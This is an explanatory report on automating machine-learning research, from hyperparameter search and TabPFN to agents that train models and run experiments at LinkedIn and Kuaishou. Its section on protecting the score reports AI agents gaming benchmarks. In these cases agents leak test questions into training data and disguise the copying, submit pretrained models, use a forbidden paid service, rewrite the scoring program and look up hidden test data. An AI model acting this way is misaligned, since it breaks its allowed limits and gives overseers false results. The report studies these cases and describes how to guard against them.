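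With so many combinations, a program needs to learn from each trial where to look next. Bayesian optimisation does this in a loop:

1. The program trains models with a few different settings and records their validation errors.
2. It fits a second, much cheaper model to these records. For settings that nobody has tried, this model predicts the validation error, *μ*, and how far off the prediction might be, *σ*.
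3. The program calculates how much each of many candidate settings could be expected to improve on the lowest error so far, *c*<sub>min</sub>.
4. It trains a model with the most promising settings, adds the result to the records and returns to step 2 until time runs out.

The usual measure in step 3 is the expected improvement. If the predicted errors follow a bell curve, it is

EI = *σ* [ *u* Φ(*u*) + *φ*(*u*) ], where *u* = (*c*<sub>min</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

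Φ(*u*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *u*, and *φ*(*u*) is the height of the curve at that point. Suppose the best error so far is 5%. One candidate has a predicted error of 4.8%, give or take 0.1 points, and another has a predicted error of 5%, give or take one point. The expected improvement is 0.20 points for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the program tries the second, more uncertain candidate, although its predicted error is higher. If that candidate turns out much worse, the program has wasted only computing time.

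The more successful of Auto-WEKA's two versions also picks every second trial at random, in case its predictions are misleading. Thornton and colleagues ran it four times in parallel, for 30 hours per run, on each of 21 datasets and compared it with a random search that took 400 processor-hours on average. Auto-WEKA had the lower cross-validation error on 20 of the 21 datasets. On test data that neither search had used, it beat both the random search and the best default algorithm on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three.

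The advantage shrank on the test data because some of the improvement during the search came from chance patterns in the training data. On a dataset of German loan applicants, Auto-WEKA had a cross-validation error of 19.6%, compared with 22.5% for the best default algorithm, but its test error was 28.3%, a point higher than the default algorithm's. Auto-WEKA did best on all 11 of the largest datasets, where such patterns matter less.

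### Stopping poor trials early

A search can save a lot of computing by dropping bad candidates early. Auto-WEKA may drop a setting after a single fold. For neural networks, a common method is successive halving, which in practice often keeps the best third of the candidates at each round. A program could start 81 candidate networks and train each for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. It would continue the best 27 to three epochs, the best nine to nine epochs, the best three to 27, and the best one to 81. That takes 297 epochs, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 networks in full.

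Successive halving may discard a network with a low learning rate that improves slowly at first but would have performed best in the end. Hyperband, an extension, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, sometimes starting with fewer candidates and training each for longer before discarding any.

Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *NNGPT*, tried to reduce the risk by training a language model to predict a network's final accuracy from its code and its results in the first two epochs. Over more than 1,200 training runs, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.78, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, it was about zero. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from some datasets being easier than others, which doesn't help in deciding which of two networks for the same castings to stop training.

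### Searching for network designs

Neural architecture search extends the same idea to network design. A widely used survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter describes each method by its search space, search strategy and way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of designs that the program may consider. If a network has 20 layers, and each can have one of four filter sizes and one of four widths, there are 16<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, possible designs. People define this space, usually by starting from designs that already work. The search strategy picks designs from it, for example at random, by Bayesian optimisation, or by evolution, which makes small changes to the best designs so far. To estimate performance, the program can train each design it picks fully, which is accurate but slow. To save time, it can train each one for only a few epochs, or let all the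 designs share one set of weights so that none has to start from scratch.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published the most famous early example, *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, in 2016. A controller network generated each design one choice at a time: filter height, filter width, number of filters, and connections to earlier layers. The program trained each design for 50 epochs and used its validation accuracy as the reward for training the controller.

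Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10. Google later reported that it used 800 graphics processors for 28 days, or about 61 years of work for one processor. The winning network had a test error of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable network designed by people. After this search, Zoph and Le tuned the winner's learning rate and a few other settings in a separate one.

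### Random search catches up

A result like that shows that the whole procedure works, but not that the controller learned anything useful. Researchers can test that by comparing the controller's designs with designs drawn at random from the same space. When Esteban Real and colleagues at Google made this comparison in 2018, reinforcement learning and evolution both reached a test error of about 3.5% on CIFAR-10, and random search reached about 4%.

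Later comparisons were less favourable. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar gave random search the same shared-weights shortcut that newer methods used. In 2019 they reported that it had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against 2.76% for DARTS, a leading method at the time, and that it did slightly better than DARTS on a language task. They also complained that published papers often left out the details needed to repeat a search. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found that the leading strategies did about as well on average as random choice, and that sharing weights often ranked designs in the wrong order. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci compared eight methods on five datasets and concluded that the tricks used to train the final network mattered more than the search.

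These findings undermined claims that a low error proved a search strategy was clever. Researchers began to include random search as a standard baseline and to publish tables of results from fully trained networks, which let anyone compare strategies with little computation.

They also changed what can be concluded from the early successes about human iteration. Random choice does well only when most designs in the space are good, and most were good because people had excluded the rest. The software removed the labour of trying designs one by one, but people had already made many of the design decisions when they drew up the space. This may hardly matter for the casting project, because six network designs performed about equally well in the gearbox study.

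### Replacing the search with one forward pass

A more radical approach for tables skips search on the new dataset. TabPFN is a neural network that takes as input a whole table of labelled rows, followed by an unlabelled row, and predicts the missing label. Its weights stay fixed, and the table works like the examples in a language model's prompt.

The network learns to do this from a huge number of artificial tables, which developers generate from random causal models, according to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026). In one table, the first column might influence the second, and both might determine the label. During training, the program hides some labels in each table and adjusts the network's weights to predict them, using the same loss as ordinary supervised training.

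*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains why this works. A network that minimises this loss comes close to the answer that probability theory prescribes:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*) *p*(*t* | *D*) d*t*

*D* is the labelled table, *x* is the new row, and *t* is one process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes and gives more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. If most of the defective castings in the table cooled quickly, processes in which fast cooling causes defects dominate the average. The developers have done the expensive work in advance, and the factory needs only a forward pass, which is a single run of the data through the network. (The current version averages eight passes over reordered copies of the table.)

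Hollmann and colleagues compared the second version of TabPFN with conventional methods in *Nature* in January 2025. Its main rivals were gradient-boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. On classification tasks, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed an ensemble of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours. The comparison covered 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, none with more than 10,000 rows or 500 columns, so the factory's dataset of 100,000 castings would have been too large to include. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), an audit of the field, has since concluded that the *Nature* paper made this version look better than the independent literature supports.

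### Larger and less tidy tables

Newer versions from Prior Labs, the company that develops the model, accept much larger tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, June 2026) compared three pretrained models, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. The pretrained models did significantly better on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another fifth. They did worse on the remaining 42. A further analysis, which also included TabPFN-3, found that two properties of a dataset predicted poor results for the pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows, and testing on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or production line.

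Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on that benchmark and six others. On TabArena, a benchmark of ordinary tables, it beat AutoGluon, a leading AutoML system, in a fifth of the time. Its lead was 130 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 68% of direct comparisons. Tuned conventional networks still did better on large tables, on new groups and on predictions about later periods, although by less than before. The company ran these tests itself, and on some of the grouped datasets it gave its own model the column identifying each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes.

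Independent results are more mixed. Polas (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*, predicted which telephone customers were about to leave and estimated how much profit an operator would make by sending offers to those at risk. The estimated profit was significantly higher with TabPFN-3.5 than with tuned trees on two of five datasets, by 1.9% and 7.6%. On a third, it was higher in all ten random splits, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. On the last two, which contain fictional customers, Polas found no significant difference. An earlier churn study had reported a decisive lead for such models over trees with default settings. Polas tuned the trees on the dataset where that lead was largest, which removed about a third of it. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost, a popular tree program, scored higher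 than TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792, and 0.792 to 0.759) but lower on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease.

Choosing an algorithm and its settings for a small or medium-sized table now takes almost no human work. It would make sense for a factory to try TabPFN before starting a search, though it would need a commercial licence to use the predictions in production. The factory could also include the photographs. One of the benchmarks uses a small frozen DINOv3 encoder to convert images into 30 extra columns, so neither the encoder nor TabPFN needs training on castings.

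People still decide what a fair test is. A random selection of past castings is the right test for a model that sorts past castings, but it makes a model that has to predict next month's look more accurate than it is. Purucker and colleagues settled such questions by hand for every dataset in their benchmark. They looked at 1,128 datasets to find the 142 they included, after trying, "with limited success", to automate part of the work with agents.

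### Language models that propose networks

Ordinary search adjusts a few settings without reading the training code. A language model can read the code, and its training data includes thousands of published networks. In NNGPT, the system of Kochnev and colleagues, people supply a task, a dataset, a measure of success, some working networks as examples and a strict output format. The language model writes the code for a new network and its training settings. The system checks the format, trains the network, records the result and uses the records to train the language model further.

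The system produced about 1,900 distinct networks in one experiment. It wrote 3,394 valid networks, including duplicates, when the prompt contained one supporting example besides the reference network. It wrote only seven when the prompt contained six supporting examples, probably because the prompt was too long. Average accuracy was 51.5% with one supporting example and 53.1% with three. Each network trained for only one epoch, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the designs would perform after full training.

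Kochnev and colleagues also asked language models to recommend settings in one attempt and compared them with Optuna, a search program that had used more than 20,000 trials. The best language model had an error of 0.603 and Optuna 0.636, where lower is better. But the language model's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.543 to 0.663, so the two may be equally good. On a separate set of 17 vision models, Optuna scored 0.589 and the same language model 0.642. Coming close without any search is still impressive, but the language model had learned from records of earlier training runs, so most of the trial and error had already happened, as with TabPFN.

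Reinforcement learning, the part of NNGPT closest to self-improvement, performed worst. After this training, the language model wrote networks that averaged 98.8% accuracy after one epoch on handwritten digits, but 1.6% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. These tests used language models with at most seven billion weights, running on one graphics card. Far larger models now exist, so the poor result is weak evidence of what the method could do today.

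### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the evolutionary strategy to whole programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. The system then prompts Google's Gemini language models to edit some of the better versions. It runs and scores the edited programs and adds them to a database, which also keeps some lower-scoring programs that work differently because one of them may lead to a better program later.

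Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a matrix calculation used in training Gemini, which sped up the calculation by 23% and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers that frees up an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969.

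The company reported these gains itself, but finding programs that users had not listed in advance is a different kind of achievement from picking a learning rate. People defined much less of the search space than in Zoph and Le's work, and their main contribution became the scoring function. Engineers can measure speed exactly and check that a faster calculation gives the same answer. A casting factory could let AlphaEvolve rewrite its image-processing code in the same way, but the score would depend on the inspector's labels, and thousands of programs would be scored on the same few photographs.

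### How much of the winner's score is luck?

Nearly every search keeps the candidate with the best validation score, and that score is partly luck. Suppose a search produces 500 casting models that are all exactly 90% accurate, and scores each on 1,000 validation photographs. The standard deviation of one model's score is then

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the highest of the 500 scores would on average lie about 3.04 standard deviations above 90%. The winner would therefore look about 2.9 points better than it is, with a score of nearly 93%, even though the search had achieved nothing. With 10,000 candidates the illusion would grow to about 3.7 points.

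In practice, the candidates are all tested on the same photographs and tend to get the same ones wrong. Almost every model gets a badly blurred picture wrong, so it lowers all the scores without giving any model an advantage. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two models, the winner's lucky margin is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At *ρ* = 0.8, a photograph that one model gets wrong has an 82% chance of being wrong for another model too, and the margin falls from 2.9 points to 1.3. If all the models made exactly the same mistakes, they would tie, and the margin would be zero. However, if the 1,000 photographs happened to be easier than usual, every score would be too high, and comparing the candidates with one another wouldn't reveal it.

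Rare defects make the problem worse. At a defect rate of 2%, the validation set contains about 20 defective castings. If each model catches 90% of defects, independently of the others, a given model has a 12% chance of catching all 20. About 61 of the 500 would appear perfect.

Searches can limit the damage. Purucker and colleagues repeated cross-validation with different divisions of the data on their smallest datasets and got better test results than with a single round. Thornton and colleagues hid 30% of the training data from Auto-WEKA until each search had ended. On Secom, a dataset from semiconductor manufacturing, settings that looked better during the search tended to do worse on the hidden data.

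These precautions help a search pick a better model, but to measure how good the winner is, the factory needs photographs that played no part in choosing it. The winner's luck doesn't carry over to them, so in the example it would score 90% on average, and usually within two points of that on 1,000 new photographs. The factory could use the 5,000 or so random photographs that the inspector labelled for the test set, provided that the search program never had access to the models' scores on them. It could use them for this only once, because if a disappointing score leads the team to restart the search, those photographs become part of the validation set and the inspector has to label new ones.

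## AI agents that run the whole experimental cycle

The search programs in the previous section choose settings and designs, but people still write most of the surrounding code and repair it when it crashes. An agent can do that work too. A person gives it a task, some data and a time limit, and it then goes through a cycle much like a data scientist's:

1. It reads the task description and looks at the data.
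2. It writes a program that prepares the data, trains a model and scores the model on a validation set.
3. It runs the program and reads the error messages and the score.
4. It repairs the program, or makes a change that might raise the score.
5. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise returns to the earlier version.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time runs out, then hands over the best version.

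### One run, hour by hour

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes extracts from the log of such a run. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had to train Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model that had only been pretrained, to solve the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It had ten hours, one graphics processor, internet access and a scoring script, but no training code or data.

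The agent first tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. It searched the web for examples of good code, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove examples that resembled the HumanEval problems. Then it started training on 203,178 examples, which was far too many. The run hit a time limit after five hours and 43 minutes, with only 38% of the training done.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time the training finished. The scoring script then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. The model now solved 28.7% of the problems. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and 20 minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62.

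An experienced engineer would probably have timed a few hundred training steps before committing half the budget to one attempt. But the agent recovered from two failures that nobody had told it to expect, which is the kind of work that earlier automation left to people. A fixed script would have reached the time limit without producing a result.

### Tree search over programs

Many agents follow a more structured procedure. The best-known design, AIDE, treats model-building as a search through a tree in which every node is a complete program. *MLE-World* (2026) describes the three operations that add a node. "Draft" writes a new program, "debug" rewrites one that failed, and "improve" makes a single change to one that works. After each run, a language model reads the output and records the validation score and whether there was a bug. AIDE starts with a few drafts, tries to debug the broken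 ones up to a fixed number of times, and otherwise improves whichever program has the best score. At the end, it submits the best program in the tree.

For the castings, AIDE might draft one program that trains a small classifier on frozen features, one that fine-tunes a whole network, and one that crashes. If the fine-tuned network scored 94% and the classifier 91%, AIDE would repair the third program and then improve whichever program scored highest. Because each improvement changes one thing, the score shows whether that change helped. However, AIDE may keep improving the highest-scoring program when a few changes to another would have produced a better one.

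ML-Master, a later design that *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) compares with AIDE, spreads its attempts more widely. It chooses the next node with a formula that Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ArchPilot*, also use:

UCT = *Q*/*N* + *C* √( ln *N*<sub>parent</sub> / *N* )

*N* is the number of times the search has visited a node, *N*<sub>parent</sub> is the same count for the node above it, and *Q* is the total reward from the node's visits. A program that fails gets a reward of −1. A working program gets 1, plus 1 if it fixed a bug and another 1 if it improved the score. The constant *C* determines how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely visited.

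If *C* is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits, a branch with 12 visits and an average reward of 1.5 has a UCT value of 1.5 + 0.50 = 2.00. Another branch with two visits and an average reward of only 1.0 has a higher value, 1.0 + 1.22 = 2.22, so the search tries it next.

Yuan and colleagues also reduced the computation each attempt needs. Their system first trains each candidate for one epoch on 10% of the data, then fully trains only the most promising ones. Such refinements seemed to help. In 2025, on a smaller version of MLE-bench, the standard benchmark, their system beat 66% of human teams on average, compared with 60% for ML-Master and 55% for AIDE.

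### A strong model in a simple loop

OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. An agent wins a medal if its predictions would have earned one in the original competition, which requires placing in roughly the top 10% of a large field or the top 40% of a small one. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, the best system, AIDE with the o1-preview model, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. Rank and colleagues mention a system from 2025 that reached 47%.

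Language models and the software around them both improved over that period, so these figures can't show which mattered more. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) isolated the effect of the surrounding software, or harness, by changing it while keeping the model, hardware and time limit fixed.

The largest effect came from letting the model run commands and edit files, instead of writing a complete program as text for the harness to run. Once the model could do this, search strategy made little difference. The researchers compared four rules for choosing which program to work on: always the latest, always the best, one picked by a formula similar to UCT, or a new one every time. The biggest gap between rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboards, and it wasn't statistically significant.

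They then removed the search rules. Their simplest agent, Malena, works in a single session for 24 hours, and the harness does little more than prompt it to continue whenever it stops. It won more medals than agents using any of the four rules. Adding more agents did not help. On 14 competitions, Malena won medals in 55.7% of its attempts when working alone, compared with 45.2% when it could delegate to helpers, 52.4% with three copies working in parallel, and 33.3% when the three copies could also message one another.

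The final comparison was with four published systems, on 30 competitions whose known faults the researchers had repaired. With the GLM 5.2 model, Malena won medals in 62.5%, against 47.1% for the best of the others. (The 2024 figure covers a different set of competitions, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

Malena's logs help explain this. Malena usually built one general pipeline and spent the rest of the day modifying it, reusing the code that loaded and split the data. Towards the end it concentrated on combining several models. So it carried out a search without an outside program directing it to. AIDE dates from a time when a language model could not run its own code or remember what it had tried, so the harness had to do both. Consistent with this, the only published system to outperform Malena did so with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, although the difference was within the margin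 of error.

The simple loop costs more than some alternatives because the model reprocesses its whole history at every turn. Malena's language-model bill was about $12 per run, compared with $2 for one rival, but renting the graphics processor for 24 hours cost $24 to $85 anyway.

Kaggle competitions are public, so the models may have learned from the winners' write-ups. Brilliantov and colleagues checked for this and added a second benchmark of 40 scientific research tasks. The best of Malena's attempts beat the published result on 22% to 27% of these tasks, depending on the model. A larger limitation is that people have already defined the task, collected and labelled the data and chosen the score before a Kaggle competition starts. The medals are therefore good evidence that agents can handle training and tuning, but very little evidence that they can handle the earlier stages.

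### Agents that train language models

PostTrainBench, the source of the HumanEval run, leaves more to the agent, which has to find its own training data. It pairs four small language models with seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, software tool use, creative writing and health advice. The agent has ten hours on one processor for each of the 28 combinations. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own training brought smaller gains.

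*TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, contains newer results along with those of its own multi-agent system.

| System | Score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Models before this training | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Untrained models with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
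| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| The developers' own trained versions | 51.1 | Both |

The best score in March was only five points above what the untrained models achieved with a few examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues suspected much of the early gain came from teaching models to answer in the right format. They expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily but to need harder techniques to get near 50%. By November the best agents had passed 30%, and the gap to the developers' versions had fallen from 28 points to 12.

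That comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers' teams used thousands of processor-hours, but they were building models for general use, while each agent trained its model for a single test. On a test of calling software functions correctly, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but the agent's model would be unsuitable as a general chatbot.

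TrainExplorer also complicates the case for simple loops. The same GLM-5.2 model scored 31.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer adds a library of over 300 research papers, from which one agent picks training methods, and a rule that each experiment may change only one component. In trials with one of the four small models, removing the library lowered the score by about five points, and removing the rule lowered it by three to four.

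One possible explanation is that agents already have the knowledge to win Kaggle competitions but are less inventive about training language models. Rank and colleagues found that all their agents used supervised fine-tuning and rarely tried anything else. The library of papers gives the model outside knowledge, which may matter more than a better search method. People set the criteria for choosing those papers, so the process still involves some human judgement.

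In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published results from a much simpler loop called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, the agent gets a working script that trains a small language model, usually with five minutes of processor time per experiment. It changes the script, runs it and checks how well the model predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the prediction error falls and reverses it otherwise. In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the error fell 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

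Karpathy then let the agent run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a larger model 11% faster. The result on the larger model matters most because a loop that keeps the best of 700 attempts will also keep some that scored well by chance. Few engineers would run that many experiments for 20 small gains. Karpathy himself provided a working script and a measure of success that a computer could calculate in minutes.

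### Production models at LinkedIn and Kuaishou

LinkedIn uses agents on the models that rank, recommend and classify content for its members. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems. AutoTorch writes new models and rewrites old ones for a different software framework. AutoResearch tries to improve models that already work.

AutoTorch begins with a sample of the data and a single processor. The agent writes the model, and a set of fixed programs tests it. One of them runs 30 training steps to check whether the loss goes down. If the model is a copy of an older one, another test compares their outputs on the same inputs. The agent uses the error reports from failed tests to repair the code, typically over about four rounds. It may train on the full dataset only after an engineer reviews and approves the result.

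Of 115 AutoTorch runs, 92 completed full training, and 77 of those (about two-thirds of all runs) met the quality requirements. LinkedIn's teams estimate that moving a model to the new framework now takes two weeks instead of eight, measured in calendar time rather than hours of work.

AutoResearch usually runs four experiments at once, each on its own copy of the current best model. When all four finish, the best resulting model becomes the new starting point if it beats the current one. After two or three days, the system compares the winner with the original model on data not used in the search. AutoResearch improved 28 of 100 production models. That is respectable for models already in use, but it isn't a reliable measure of unattended research, because engineers can tell the agent which ideas to explore and which to avoid.

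People remain involved at several points. Engineers approve the design before full training, sign off on copies that score below 90 out of 100 for fidelity, and decide what to deploy. Some models also need manual repairs, which take about two days of an engineer's time. When an agent finds a fault in the experiment software itself, its fix goes through the normal code review. All of LinkedIn's reported results come from stored data, so they don't show how members respond to the new models.

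*AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that does test its changes on users. Its agents propose ideas based on past experiments, write the code and run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. In three weeks, three of these automated workers turned 374 ideas into ten changes fit to launch, a success rate of 2.7%, which is close to that of Karpathy's loop.

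Kuaishou says the changes increased the time people spend in the app by 0.561% and are worth over 100 million yuan a year in revenue. It also claims 3.7 times the business value of an engineer working manually. All these figures come from the company itself and cover a short period. People review the proposals before the agents write any code, and every deployment has to pass both human review and automatic checks. The agents have taken over much of the labour and many of the decisions in human iteration, but people still approve the work. They also choose the goal, since an A/B test that measures time spent in the app can't determine whether more of it is good for users.

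### Machines that the agent has never seen

A factory that buys a second casting machine needs a model that works on that one too. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested agents on this kind of problem with 24 public datasets about machine maintenance, covering equipment such as bearings, batteries, jet engines and wind turbines. The agent gets labelled data from some of the machines and has two hours to deliver a finished program. The researchers then run the program on machines the agent has never seen. (Three of the datasets have no separate machines, so the test there uses new operating conditions.) The score is

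*S* = 100 × max(0, 1 − *E*/*B*)

where *E* is the program's error and *B* is the average error of two simple models that nobody tuned for the task. A score of 50 means that the program halved the error, and a program that doesn't run scores zero.

The four large language models in the study scored between 30.8 (GPT-6 Luna) and 43.0 (GPT-6 Astra). Two AutoML systems scored 11.6 and 13.5, or 18.7 when the researchers gave them standard measurements calculated from the sensor signals. The strongest agent also implemented 20 published methods from their papers, but only six of the 30 resulting programs beat its own design for the same data. Some of those papers reported accuracies above 99% at diagnosing bearing faults, but the agent's versions of their methods reached only 58–67% on bearings missing from the training data.

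So the pipelines that agents deliver often work on unfamiliar machines, and work better than the alternatives in this study, but they are still far from dependable. Even Astra removed less than half of the simple models' error on average, and in 8.6% of its runs the program did worse than those models. A factory would need labelled examples from the new machine to know whether it had one of the bad programs.

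To find the source of the strongest agent's advantage, the researchers then had the agents' finished designs written up as plans of a few hundred words, without code, and gave each plan to another agent to carry out. Luna's score rose from 31.0 to 36.8 when it used Astra's plans. Astra's score fell from 44.2 to 31.5 with Luna's plans, almost the same as Luna's own score. When Astra had to write its plans without seeing any data, it scored only 29.5. Its coding skill and general knowledge of machines therefore explain little of its lead. Most of the lead came from examining the data, trying things and revising the design, as people do in human iteration.

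This freedom also lets agents exploit flaws in the data. In a dataset about air-conditioning equipment, the people who collected the data had introduced faults into every unit on the same schedule. Most of the large models found that the time of a reading predicted the fault and used this in their programs. Testing on held-back units couldn't reveal the problem because those units had followed the same schedule. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

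All the tasks came with labelled data from similar machines, so the study can't show how agents would perform on a completely new type of machine. The use of public datasets is another concern because Astra identified 22 of the 24 from their documentation, although its lead over AutoML was about as large on less familiar ones. Results on single datasets varied by more than 30 points between runs of the same agent, so the averages are much more reliable than any individual score. A factory that can't send its data to an outside company would have to use a smaller model. Qwen3.6, which runs on a single workstation, failed to produce a working program in 17 of 58 runs and scored 14.3.

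### How much research do agents do at AI companies?

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research is automated. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, and nobody outside the company can check the figures.

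OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with an unattended cycle. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

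Kirgis and colleagues provided an outside check in July 2026 with *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

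Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they fit Amodei's distinction between tasks with verifiable results and tasks without them. In a Kaggle competition, an agent can tell from its score whether its latest change helped, but in research someone has to judge whether the question was worth asking.

### Why the score has to be protected

An agent judged by a score may find a way to raise it without doing the task. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run on PostTrainBench and found 23 suspected violations in the later part of their evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. It sometimes put test questions into the training data, and once it renamed the copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a model and then submitted one already trained by its developer.

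One agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted after two and a half hours that the rules did not allow it to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it used the service to generate data anyway. The researchers think the rule had dropped out of its context by then. In an earlier trial, an agent rewrote the scoring program to inflate its result.

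Such behaviour also makes the agents' abilities harder to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was higher if runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test, counted as successes rather than failures. METR did not regard the resulting figures as robust.

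An unattended loop is especially likely to exploit a flaw in its score, even without any intention to cheat, because it makes so many attempts. If one experiment in 1,000 exploits the flaw, an engineer who tries ten ideas has about a 1% chance of running into it, and would probably be suspicious of the result. A loop that runs 700 experiments has about a 50% chance. It also keeps whatever scores best. If the flaw lifts a casting model's score from 94% to 99%, the loop will reject a real improvement to 95% and build every later version on the faulty one.

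The simplest protection is to give the agent no access to or control over the scoring. In the machine-maintenance benchmark, agents never had access to the scoring code or the test machines' labels, and the researchers ran each finished program in a separate process. At LinkedIn, a separate program keeps the records and compares the experiments, so the agents don't choose the winner. An agent with internet access can still look up information about hidden tests. In the maintenance study, Kimi K3 looked up how long one of them had lasted and wrote the figure into its program, but it got the number wrong and lost points.

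None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing. The air-conditioning programs broke no rules, and their test data were hidden. Similarly, if one camera took most of the pictures of defective castings, an agent that tried hundreds of designs would very likely find one that recognises the camera, and a locked test set wouldn't expose it. The inspector could prevent this by mentioning the camera before the agent starts.

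## Automatic monitoring, retraining and release

Once a casting model is in use, software can already detect many kinds of drift, then train, test and install a replacement. How far this process can run without people depends mainly on whether and how soon it gets correct answers from the factory floor.

### New inputs and new answers

Suppose the factory replaces its camera, and the new photographs are sharper and slightly blue. Engineers call this data drift. The distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the correct label for each casting does not. If the factory has kept some labelled castings, it can photograph them again and train on the new pictures without asking the inspector to relabel them.

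Now suppose the camera stays the same but a customer stops accepting light scratches. The photographs look the same, but some castings that used to count as sound now count as defective. This is concept drift, a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the input. A monitor that checks only the photographs can't detect it. Retraining on the old labels would make things worse, because the new version would learn the old standard. Somebody has to tell the software about the customer's decision or supply labels that reflect it.

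A third signal is the model's own output. If it rejected 2% of castings last month and rejects 5% now, something has changed. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the data-software vendor Snowflake, calls this prediction drift and recommends it as an early warning. Drift alone doesn't identify the cause, which could be a dirty lens or a bad batch of metal that the model is correctly rejecting.

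### How quickly do models decay?

The most quoted figure on decay comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the closing prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 releases. Each time, they trained the model on a year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from some days or months later. They measured decay as

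*E*<sub>rel</sub> = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at the time of training)

so a value of 1 means no decay and 2 means that the error has doubled.

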